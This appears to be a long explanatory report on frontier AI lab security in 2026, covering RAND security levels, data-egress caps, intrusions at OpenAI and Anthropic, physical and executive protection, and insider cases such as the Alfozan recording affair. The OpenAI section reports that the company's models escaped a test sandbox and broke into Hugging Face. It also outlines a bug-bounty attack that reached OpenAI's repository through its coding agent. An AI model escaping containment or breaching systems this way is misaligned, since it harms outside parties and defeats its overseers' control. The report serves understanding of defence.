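Anthropic considers its caps on outgoing data, known as egress bandwidth controls, more experimental than the rest. The caps rely on the size of frontier model weights, which runs to terabytes. A thief could copy two terabytes in about 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need about 23 days at a megabyte per second, giving the security team far longer to notice. Anthropic called its first caps preliminary and gave no figures for them. To set them up, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also made intrusions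 easier to detect.

The caps are hard to apply because they have to leave room for the answers a lab constantly sends to customers. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about them. Some thought caps extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

Anthropic also divides its network into segments, so that an intruder on one machine cannot move freely to the others. It may eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and it regards the caps as a step in that direction.

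Attackers can also get in by altering the lab's own code or corrupting outside software that the lab uses. For its most sensitive repositories, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on each one, and a designated team to look after critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes to less sensitive files, and Anthropic says these measures did not significantly slow its engineers. Employees' computers run only approved programs, which stops simpler malware.

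To catch intruders who get past these barriers, Anthropic collects its security logs in one place, where software looks for suspicious activity. It also plants decoys, called honeypots. Employees have no reason to touch them, so any contact suggests an intruder. Outside specialists simulate attacks to find weaknesses the company has overlooked.

Anthropic had expected the standard to occupy 5–10% of its staff, and 5.2% worked in security or related jobs when the standard took effect. The company had more than 100 controls and was still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to them. These gaps matter more than the number of controls because an intruder may need only one. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to an early design, but Anthropic did not list them.

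### Protecting research methods

Caps on outgoing data do little to protect research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), another RAND report, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, points out that a valuable method may be revealed by a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It identifies 44 ways to steal such methods and proposes five "insight security levels", matched to the same classes of attacker as the levels for model weights.

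Their main remedy is to compartmentalise the research, so that few people know a whole method and only those who need the details can get them. The first two levels mostly extend what companies already do. At the third, the lab formally classifies its research and separates its networks accordingly. At the top two, it may need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

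Thiergart thought that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US government programmes would reduce labs' productivity too much. According to Reuters' sources in The Indian Express, OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and some employees feared that a determined intruder could find crucial information there. OpenAI and one of the sources said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

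### How secure the labs are

Labs do not publish their own RAND security levels, so the available ratings are guesses by informed outsiders. In February 2024, Ladish put most labs between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, though a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from around May 2026, put the companies at about SL3.

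These estimates suggest modest progress over two years, during which the models became much more dangerous to lose. They rest on judgement rather than measurement, and the people who made them all wanted labs to spend more on security. The growth of the security teams is easier to establish. In 2022 Anthropic's team consisted of Ladish and one colleague, both part-time, and by early 2024 it had a few dozen people.

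A lab's security can also be more uneven than a single rating shows. By February 2026 Anthropic was restricting which programs its computers could run, a measure that *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts towards SL4. Anthropic's caps on outgoing data only partly met that level, because the company enforced them in the network and not in hardware.

Anthropic still made elementary mistakes that spring. In March a badly configured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview, a powerful model that the company had not yet announced. Later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began a limited release of the model. RAND had warned that strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another.

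Cathedral Systems got into Anthropic's systems in October. Cathedral emphasised the technical discussions it had reached on Slack, while Anthropic emphasised the contact details and account records. Both accounts may be true, since Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that Cathedral read the technical discussions in the statement reported by The Indian Express. Neither company mentioned stolen model weights. Cathedral's chief executive did not respond when Reuters asked for comment.

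### The intrusions at OpenAI

In November 2026 Reuters published an account of OpenAI's security based partly on information from five people familiar with the company. They said employees had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some left those conversations thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Several former employees were not surprised when a hidden recorder turned up in an executive conference room in October.

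Complaints covered both the shared code repository and internal tools. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of tools such as its sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and OpenAI did not always check the changes for security problems, according to the account in The Indian Express.

Those sandboxes became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that the models combined several weaknesses, including previously unknown software flaws and login details leaked online. It has not been established whether an unreviewed change to a sandbox also contributed.

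A hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023. The company told its employees in April of that year but did not tell the public, who learned of the intrusion only in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, OpenAI did not disclose it because the hacker had stolen no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties.

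Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, thought this missed the point, because a state such as China could have broken in just as easily. He had written an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and he shared it with some board members after the intrusion. His argument is persuasive, since anyone who takes over one employee's account can read the Slack channels open to all staff.

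The Hacktron break-in of July 2026 showed how much an attacker could reach through one employee's account. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that Hacktron's researchers started from a bug in OpenAI's public community forum and reached its shared code repository in less than 72 hours. They got from the forum to the repository through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which an employee had connected to the repository. People can also connect such agents to Slack and email, so Hacktron thought it could in theory have reached far more.

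The researchers were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme. As proof, they proposed one harmless code change, then stopped without reading the source code. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they used a version of Claude with looser restrictions for authorised security work. An older Claude model failed at the task before a newer one, Opus 5, succeeded. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500.

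A shared repository helps engineers and their coding agents work across a large codebase, but it does not isolate projects as separate repositories do. Agents increase the risk because they can have broad, lasting access. One remedy Plumb raises is to distinguish what an agent can read from what it can change or merge into the main code. This limits sabotage but does not prevent theft, which requires only read access.

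OpenAI told Reuters that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world, that it invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions show that its security programme identifies and responds to risks. It also said it now regularly reviews its internal tools. This statement addresses the complaints about the present more than those about the past, and the word "now" suggests that the sources were right about the reviews. OpenAI responded quickly to Hacktron, but outsiders found the way in.

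### OpenAI's security overhaul in 2026

In August OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for this, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's abilities in cyber security. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company tightened sandboxes and permissions across its research systems. Sottiaux also transferred a quarter of the production engineers in August.

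OpenAI also gave its own models more of the defensive work. They check code changes, search the company's systems for routes an attacker could take, and sort almost all security alerts before a person sees them. According to Help Net Security, some alerts trigger limited automatic responses, but people still make the decisions that have serious consequences.

By November OpenAI had concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to break through these barriers. OpenAI built them to contain its models, but they should also make it harder for a thief to get data out of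 the cluster.

RAND relies most heavily on isolation at its top security levels, and OpenAI has moved in that direction, but it has not shown that it meets SL4 or SL5. RAND asks for much more than isolated storage of the weights. For example, OpenAI would also have to verify its hardware and vet its suppliers.

On 2 November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced its next internal security sprint in a post titled *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI*. Outside researchers will work with OpenAI's staff and use its models to attack and strengthen its systems. OpenAI named Cathedral Systems as the partner, the company that had said it broke into Anthropic only days earlier. Reuters published its report the next day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). OpenAI had already run one large-scale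 sprint and had been changing its systems since the summer, which suggests that the new sprint was not simply a reaction to the press, despite its timing.

### Speed against security

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, doubts that labs will ever put security first. He wrote on X that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries. Extra security can delay research, and Reuters noted that it might also complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

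Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, explained why market incentives don't lead companies to invest enough in security. A company bears only part of the harm if somebody compromises its models. For example, if a foreign government plants a hidden flaw for use in a war, the company's profits are unaffected in peacetime. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo also argued that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

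Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a lab's total budget, and possibly five years of research and development. He thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and a few to SL4, but no further. He still called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety, because engineers already know a great deal about securing complicated systems, whereas aligning AI may depend on science that nobody has done yet. He wanted governments and labs to work on it together, with governments helping to fix the incentives.

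DePue's account of how executives behave under competition is much the same as Ladish and Nevo's. The two sides disagree about whether governments can change the conditions, and whether labs can find protections that slow their work less.

Nevo wants the US government to pay for tools that labs could adopt quickly if a model became critical to national security. Developing these tools would not in itself slow anybody down. As part of the plan, American intelligence agencies would attack important AI systems every quarter to find weaknesses that commercial testers would miss. The last step is highly secure, government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. RAND has also studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, and found that enforcement requires ways to verify compliance and penalties for those who fall short.

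Some government security methods suit labs badly, so money and official help would not be enough. Many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and Thiergart thought the companies could not replace them. Security clearances take too long for the industry, and engineers don't want to move to the desert to work beside an isolated data centre. She proposed adapting government methods where possible and inventing new ones where not. She also suggested offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to labs that reach a high level of security.

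Later events weaken the strongest version of DePue's claim. In November 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow its releases, and that it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. So a leading lab will give up some speed. But OpenAI tightened these requirements after its models had broken into another company, and they cover alignment and monitoring as well as security. They are therefore weak evidence of whether a lab would accept the demands of SL5 before anything had gone wrong.

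Protecting the most dangerous models first would be a less burdensome way to begin. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that labs apply SL4 protection or better to internal models that are riskier than the ones they sell. These include versions without safeguards and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Labs would first need a full inventory of their internal models, because some never go through the tests that would reveal how dangerous they are. Part of the burden would fall on safety researchers, who use many of these models, but a lab could learn what working under the stricter rules is like before imposing them on everyone.

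## How labs protect people, offices and data centres

Many network protections do little if a stranger can walk up to the machines, so RAND's security levels include guards as well as software. In 2026, corporate security teams also had to deal with people who wanted to hurt a lab's staff and had no apparent interest in its secrets.

### Guards, doors and the operations room

In early 2024 or before, OpenAI advertised for a manager to run physical security at its San Francisco offices. The manager would write procedures for each site, handle emergencies and stay in touch with the police. Facilities staff and the Global Security Operations Center, a central room from which staff monitor many sites at once, also help control who can open which doors. OpenAI wanted someone who had managed large teams of contracted uniformed guards.

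Most guards at lab offices seem to work for contractors. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) names Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld among the firms that supply them. A lab can therefore lose its guards over a pay dispute it has no part in. In late August 2026 Allied Universal warned of a possible strike, and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days. The union said it had not threatened to strike on those days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. On 2 September its members authorised a strike, and they walked out later that month, as KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reported.

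The 14,000 figure covers union guards across California, including some at hospitals and transport sites, according to *灣區科技巨頭保全明晨擬罷工 全加州1.4萬人最後協商*, a Chinese-language report in World Journal. It is unclear how many of them guard AI labs. The report cites University of California, Berkeley research that found the median guard in the state earns $20.09 an hour, compared with $28.16 for all workers, and that annual staff turnover reached 91.6% in 2024. Labs may pay their contractors more than average, but if turnover at their offices is close to that rate, they are constantly giving new people access to their buildings, which makes careful vetting difficult.

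*SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage* (Jones, 2026) reported that guards also complained of understaffing and inadequate training. One guard at Google's Mountain View campus told World Journal that one or two people sometimes cover 10 to 15 buildings at night, and that an intruder had got in during a shift change and stolen a laptop. He sits on the union's bargaining committee, so he has a reason to emphasise the gaps, but Google could easily check his account of the theft.

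### Executives, travel and hidden devices

Executive protection has grown quickly at Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times described online posts by one current and one former member of the company's security staff. One wrote that his job in 2025 was to protect the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that it soon expanded to protecting the founders, other top executives and their families, anywhere in the world.

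Anthropic reported spending $2.7 million on "personal security services" for staff, including Amodei, in its filing for a stock market listing, according to World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」*, which retells a New York Post story. The software company Palantir spent a similar amount in 2025, nearly $3 million, up 150% in a year. Oracle spent $5.6 million, most of it on security at the home of its co-founder Larry Ellison.

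Equilar, a firm that analyses company filings, found that 38.1% of technology companies in the S&P 500 share index disclosed spending on executive protection in 2025, up from 26.8% in 2021. These percentages don't measure how much companies spent, and some of the rise could come from fuller disclosure. They exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private in 2025.

Protecting executives when they travel involves monitoring events as well as providing bodyguards. Staff at Anthropic's operations centre described one trip in a podcast, which Daniel Boguslaw reported on for The American Prospect in September 2026. An executive was in a large city where activists had planned a protest. Samdesk, which sells alerts about unfolding events, told Anthropic roughly an hour ahead that the organisers had moved the protest forward. Anthropic's staff chose another route and brought the executive into the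 hotel through a service entrance.

Ordinary employees have no bodyguards, so the labs try to make them harder to recognise. World Journal reports that OpenAI asks staff not to wear its logo outside the office, and that Anthropic has almost entirely banned branded merchandise and reminds people to hide their badges when they leave. Staff are also supposed to wipe whiteboards before leaving a meeting room and to fit privacy screens to phones used on public transport. These precautions take little effort and help against both attackers and spies.

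Threat intelligence staff try to identify dangers before guards have to deal with them. In August 2026 Anthropic advertised for a specialist to investigate and write assessments of particular people, groups and events, at a salary of $180,000 to $230,000. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that labs have also hired from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies.

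Spies can also hide surveillance devices in offices. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it would start sweeping its offices for them, a practice known as technical surveillance countermeasures, according to NBC Los Angeles. A device planted after a sweep can record until the next one, so cameras and door controls have to cover the time in between. The OpenAI conference room where staff found a recorder in September 2026 had no camera when someone planted the recorder, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

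### The incidents of April 2026

On 10 April 2026, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting an exterior gate on fire. Less than an hour later the man went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and told guards he would burn it down and kill everyone inside. Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene and a lighter, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. Nobody was hurt, and officials did not say whether Altman had been at home.

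The man accused of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's home faces state charges including attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a guard at the house, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). He also faces federal charges over the firebomb. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis and called the charges excessive, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July, a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The hearing's outcome is not established.

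The man's writings described AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and prosecutors said he was carrying the names and addresses of executives at several AI companies. Someone who threatens one lab may therefore also threaten its competitors, so the labs' security teams have a reason to share warnings with each other.

Probably no one could have identified him as a threat from his public messages. About two years before the attack, he had joined an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the rapid development of AI, and he posted about 34 messages there. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence and that one had been flagged as "ambiguous". It condemned the attack and said he had no role in the group.

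Early on Sunday 12 April, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a firearm and recovered several guns. Nobody reported any injuries. World Journal calls this a second attack on Altman's home and reports that prosecutors charged both suspects, who pleaded not guilty. But the arrests were for suspected negligence, which does not show that the suspects were aiming at Altman or knew whose house it was.

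On 15 April, a man got into Anthropic's San Francisco lobby by tailgating, or following closely behind an employee who had swiped a badge. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it, said the executive was "going to be killed", and claimed he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. Anthropic tells its security staff to calm such situations down and not to detain people. The badge reader worked as designed, but the man got in because an employee did not notice him or did not stop him. A turnstile that admits one person at a time would help, as would staff willing to challenge a stranger at the door.

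### From first message to police report

An Anthropic spokesman told the Journal that the company tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. He did not describe the steps, but several incidents show how a report of a threat can pass through the company.

Someone first has to notice the threat. A guard may meet the person at the door, or an analyst may find a public post. Anthropic also monitors chats with Claude for threatening phrases and content, according to a Florida arrest report described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. Severe cases go to human reviewers, who can report them to the police. The Florida case involved a threat against a sheriff's office, but Anthropic presumably finds threats against its own staff in much the same way.

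Security staff have to judge whether a person who makes a threat means it. In April a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to skin employees' children as punishment for what he saw as the theft of his work. Police classed it as a terroristic threat but arrested nobody, and the man said he did not want to hurt anyone. In June a man in Oklahoma wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol because nobody would talk to him about a refund. Anthropic's security staff reported him to the police.

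A single message is poor evidence of what someone will do. A record of earlier contacts lets staff see whether the person's messages are becoming more specific, or whether they have started to turn up in person. According to the spokesman, Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police, which suggests the process identifies some of the right people. Judging how well it predicts danger would also require knowing how many of the people it tracked never did anything further.

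Anthropic has handled the last step, reporting to the police, in different ways. On 14 August a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic alerted the San Francisco police but refused to show them the messages, citing its internal policy, according to a San Francisco Standard article that Boguslaw summarises. The man told the newspaper he had been joking. Police did not arrest or charge him.

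Anthropic shared more in November, after a South Korean man told Claude on the 24th that he would blow up the company's headquarters and send explosives as cargo. It gave his messages and user information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. They traced him through his IP address. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI* reports that officers searched his flat on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby, and found nothing dangerous. He, too, said he had been joking, out of frustration with Claude's answers. The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* reports that police closed the case, but IBTimes UK reported that possible charges were still under review.

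On 10 September, between the two cases, a version of Anthropic's privacy policy took effect that allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to people or property. It is not known whether this explains the difference. Withholding messages protects the user's privacy, but police must then assess a threat they cannot read. An officer who could see an obvious joke in context might decide not to visit.

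### Data centres and the companies that own them

Liferaft, which sells threat monitoring to large companies, told the Journal that online threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May 2026, then fell somewhat in June. Liferaft has a commercial interest in alarming figures, and without the underlying counts, a sevenfold rise could mean a few more messages or thousands more. Some of the messages may also have been reactions to the firebombing, which happened in the middle of the period. Police records confirm several serious threats in these months but cannot show how fast threats grew.

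The evidence for data centres is even weaker. Liferaft's figure combines data centres with executives, and the San Francisco police records cover threats against people who work at Anthropic and OpenAI. An online threat against a data centre also does not show that anyone had the means to carry it out.

The owner of a rented data centre normally arranges the guards. The lab can negotiate for stricter checks or the right to inspect, but it cannot simply post its own guards. It is not established how Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and SpaceXAI divide these duties.

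A lab has more influence over a site built to its own specification, especially if its security staff are involved from the start of construction, as Anthropic intends. Fences, entrances and camera positions are easier to change on a plan than after the site is built. Construction also brings in many outside workers, and one of them could hide a device that later inspections would miss.

Warnings can be delayed when a lab and the owner of its data centre divide responsibility for security. An analyst at the lab may be the first to find a threat against the site, while the guards who need to hear about it work for the owner or the owner's contractor. The lab and the owner therefore need a direct line between their operations rooms and an agreement on who calls the police.

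Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, as it does water and electricity. Boguslaw expects this would give labs more access to intelligence from federal agencies. That could help protect data centres, but he fears officials would also start to treat people who campaign against the sites as extremists.

### Openness and public trust

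Anthropic's job advertisement for an intelligence specialist lists activism among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism, crime and targeting by foreign states. A security team has good reasons to know when a protest will block a street, but peaceful protesters may reasonably wonder what the company records about people like them.

Boguslaw calls Anthropic's approach "pre-crime", citing a security manager who said on the podcast that the goal was to move from reacting to threats to predicting and preventing them. His evidence shows that Anthropic monitors protests near its executives and tracks individuals whose behaviour worries it. He gives no example of the company reporting somebody to the police for peaceful protest. But Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment, and in its statement to the Journal it did not say who can be put on its list or how long they stay there.

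Protection also reduces contact between the labs and their critics. An executive who enters by the service door avoids a possible confrontation, but also doesn't hear from the people outside. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* records that the technology writer Brian Merchant mocked the hotel episode on those grounds. Some technology leaders now keep quiet about AI to avoid attention, and others who had warned about job losses now talk about benefits instead, so the public hears less from people who know what is coming. Fear of attack is probably only one reason for this, since warnings about lost jobs are also bad for business.

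Amodei has attributed the hostility towards AI to a crisis of trust, in which ordinary people suspect that companies and governments are always looking for new ways to take advantage of them. Secretive monitoring is likely to strengthen that suspicion. An instruction to calm an intruder down, or a guard in ordinary clothes, does less damage to trust because it protects people without treating every visitor as a danger.

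Reporting users to the police for what they type is harder to reconcile with trust, because people often treat a chatbot as private. But labs have strong reasons to report. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to warn police about a user who later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expects that as AI companies become more hated, they will come under pressure to report people who pose no danger. Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, but it does not count the cases that Anthropic itself refers to the police. Publishing the number of referrals, and how many led to charges, would help outsiders judge whether Goldman is right.

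## How labs handle insider risk

Guards and badge readers keep strangers out, but employees already have badges and logins. To catch an employee who leaks, steals or sabotages, a lab has to notice a change in how that person uses their access. The signs appear in different departments. Cyber security staff have the logs of who opened which file, corporate security staff have camera footage and badge records, and personnel staff know who has had a warning or handed in their notice. Lawyers advise on what the company may search and whether the evidence would justify a dismissal.

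Insider risk staff work in cyber security at OpenAI and on the physical security side at Anthropic. In either position, they have only part of the evidence and have to ask colleagues for the rest.

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI, with secretly recording conversations at the company. The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which is less serious than espionage or theft of trade secrets. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and has not yet been tried. The case shows how evidence can be spread across many departments.

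### Screening

Before hiring someone, a company can check their identity, past jobs, degrees and criminal record. Such a check would probably have found nothing worrying about Alfozan. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* says he had been a senior systems engineer at Meta and a founding engineer at Nash, an AI logistics company. It also says his LinkedIn profile lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which summarises a Fortune article, adds that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and held a green card since 2020.

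Much of what prosecutors find suspicious happened after OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025. They allege that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and he replied "100", which prosecutors read as full agreement. Alfozan also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*.

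Many engineers get job offers from abroad and wait for their shares to vest before deciding. But a lab that screens staff only once will miss a relationship that becomes important later. Repeating the checks would help a little, though no employer can routinely read its staff's private messages.

### Limiting who knows what

A lab can also reduce the damage any one employee could do. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a practice called information tenting. While the company was developing its o1 reasoning model, code-named Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the Strawberry "tent" before discussing the project in shared office spaces. OpenAI also kept much of its proprietary technology on offline systems, put fingerprint readers on some rooms, and blocked unapproved outgoing internet connections.

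These limits had gaps, as the Hacktron break-in showed a year later. They also slow research, because a researcher outside a tent cannot suggest solutions to the people inside it, and may spend weeks on a problem those people have already solved. Safety staff cannot object to a design they don't know about. Nobody outside the labs can say how much the limits slow research, but the effect probably depends on how well managers choose who needs to know.

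Apart from Anthropic's controls on access to model weights, it is not established how many clearance levels its staff have or what each one allows. One boundary became public in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic agreed to give METR staff much the same access as employees to its offices, hardware and internal tools. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic's employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures (the models' internal designs), which Anthropic thinks carry a high risk of leaking. The principle that staff-like access does not include everything also applies to AI agents.

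Limiting staff to information about their own projects does little to protect meetings of executives, who need to know about many projects at once. People often discussed proprietary research, product plans, dealings with governments and commercial relationships in the room where OpenAI found the recorder, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone listening there could learn about several restricted projects in an afternoon.

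### What each team at OpenAI could have seen

The earliest alleged signs inside OpenAI were in the company's own software. Alfozan used an AI productivity tool for about a month, until 16 September, and prosecutors say he asked it about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and executives' locations. According to a court filing described by The Indian Express, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn who from OpenAI was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Investigators also reported access to a folder titled "Saudi Gov Docs".

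Someone also used an account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask a chatbot how to build, install and conceal recording equipment. Investigators say the account shared several identifiers with his own. Some of the questions were about remote listening and encryption, and some were specifically about the device that OpenAI later found, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

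According to the complaint, that device was installed on about 28 September. It was an encrypted recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the conference room's television. OpenAI staff found it two days later. Cameras had shown Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorised to enter it.

The table sets out these alleged signs by who was in a position to notice them.

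| Who could have noticed | Alleged sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Questions about executives and meeting rooms; access to a folder of Saudi government documents | Employees use internal tools to find people, rooms and documents |
| Corporate security | Repeated appearances near a restricted room | Employees walk past meeting rooms all day |
| Safeguards staff, if the chatbot was OpenAI's | Questions about building and hiding a recorder | Hobbyists and journalists ask about recorders too |
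| Personnel staff | An employee waiting for his stock to vest | Many employees with stock do the same |
| Nobody at OpenAI, without his phone or travel records | Messages from a Saudi royal; a one-way ticket to Riyadh | People have friends, family and job offers abroad |

Most of these signs mean little on their own. Someone who asks where executives meet and then keeps appearing outside their conference room is more suspicious, but a log analyst would have to see the camera footage to connect the two. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI made that connection before staff found the recorder.

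The pattern is also much easier to see with hindsight. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, one of whom is stealing from it, and its detection software wrongly flags 1% of the others each month. Investigators would then have to look into about 50 innocent people each time. Combining evidence from several departments reduces false alarms, but more colleagues then learn who is under suspicion.

OpenAI may have been late to notice the recording. In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that he had AI-generated transcripts of some of them, and had sorted the files by date and renamed them by content. The device behind the television was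 installed only at the end of September. If prosecutors are right about the dates, someone had already been recording for weeks, either with other equipment or with the same device in another place.

Prosecutors also say he appears to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, a file-sharing service. If he did that from his own computer at home, OpenAI's network controls could not have stopped it. Physical measures, such as device sweeps and cameras, had a better chance.

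### Investigation and referral

After staff found the recorder, OpenAI quickly used its own models to identify the device and its origin, and concluded that a particular employee had planted it, according to Zee News' *OpenAI finds hidden recording device in office, employee arrested after FBI referral*. The room had no camera when the recorder was planted, but OpenAI evidently installed one afterwards and waited to see who came back. Footage from 5 October shows Alfozan in the room, apparently checking behind the television. Later that day, security staff searched a bag he had left unattended in another room and found his identification and a second, similar recorder, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*.

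Firing Alfozan at that point would have ended his access but also warned him. OpenAI instead coordinated the dismissal with federal investigators and fired him on 9 October, the day of his arrest. Waiting was also risky, because a suspect who stays in his job may keep recording, copy more files or leave the country. Alfozan had a ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyer disputes that he was about to flee, citing a US citizenship interview on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

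The authorities can collect evidence that a company can't. They searched Alfozan's home and phone and found electronic components similar to those in the recorder, and photographs of television panels in other OpenAI rooms. Prosecutors think he may have been preparing to install more devices. His lawyer says he cooperated with investigators and let them examine his phone.

A lab that refers a case also loses control over how others describe it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the arrest as a reason for America to win "the global super intelligence race". In November, however, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. About a week later they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, according to Hindustan Times'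 *‘No spy story’*. Those findings are serious but do not show that he gave anything to a foreign government. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan on 19 October. On 24 November he changed his mind and set a $1 million bond, with a curfew and a GPS ankle monitor. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, citing Alfozan's extensive communications with Saudi officials. They were due to argue the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, but the outcome is not established. The trial is set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*), though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

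### The conviction of a Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a former Google employee convicted by a San Francisco jury in January 2026, secretly worked for two Chinese technology companies while he took Google's files, according to the original charges in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. The indictment alleged that he copied text from company files into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The uploads began in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Copying the text into new documents let him avoid moving the original files, which Google would have been more likely to detect.

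The indictment also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so corporate security's records would have shown him at work in California. Comparing those records with a log of where he was connecting from could have revealed the discrepancy.

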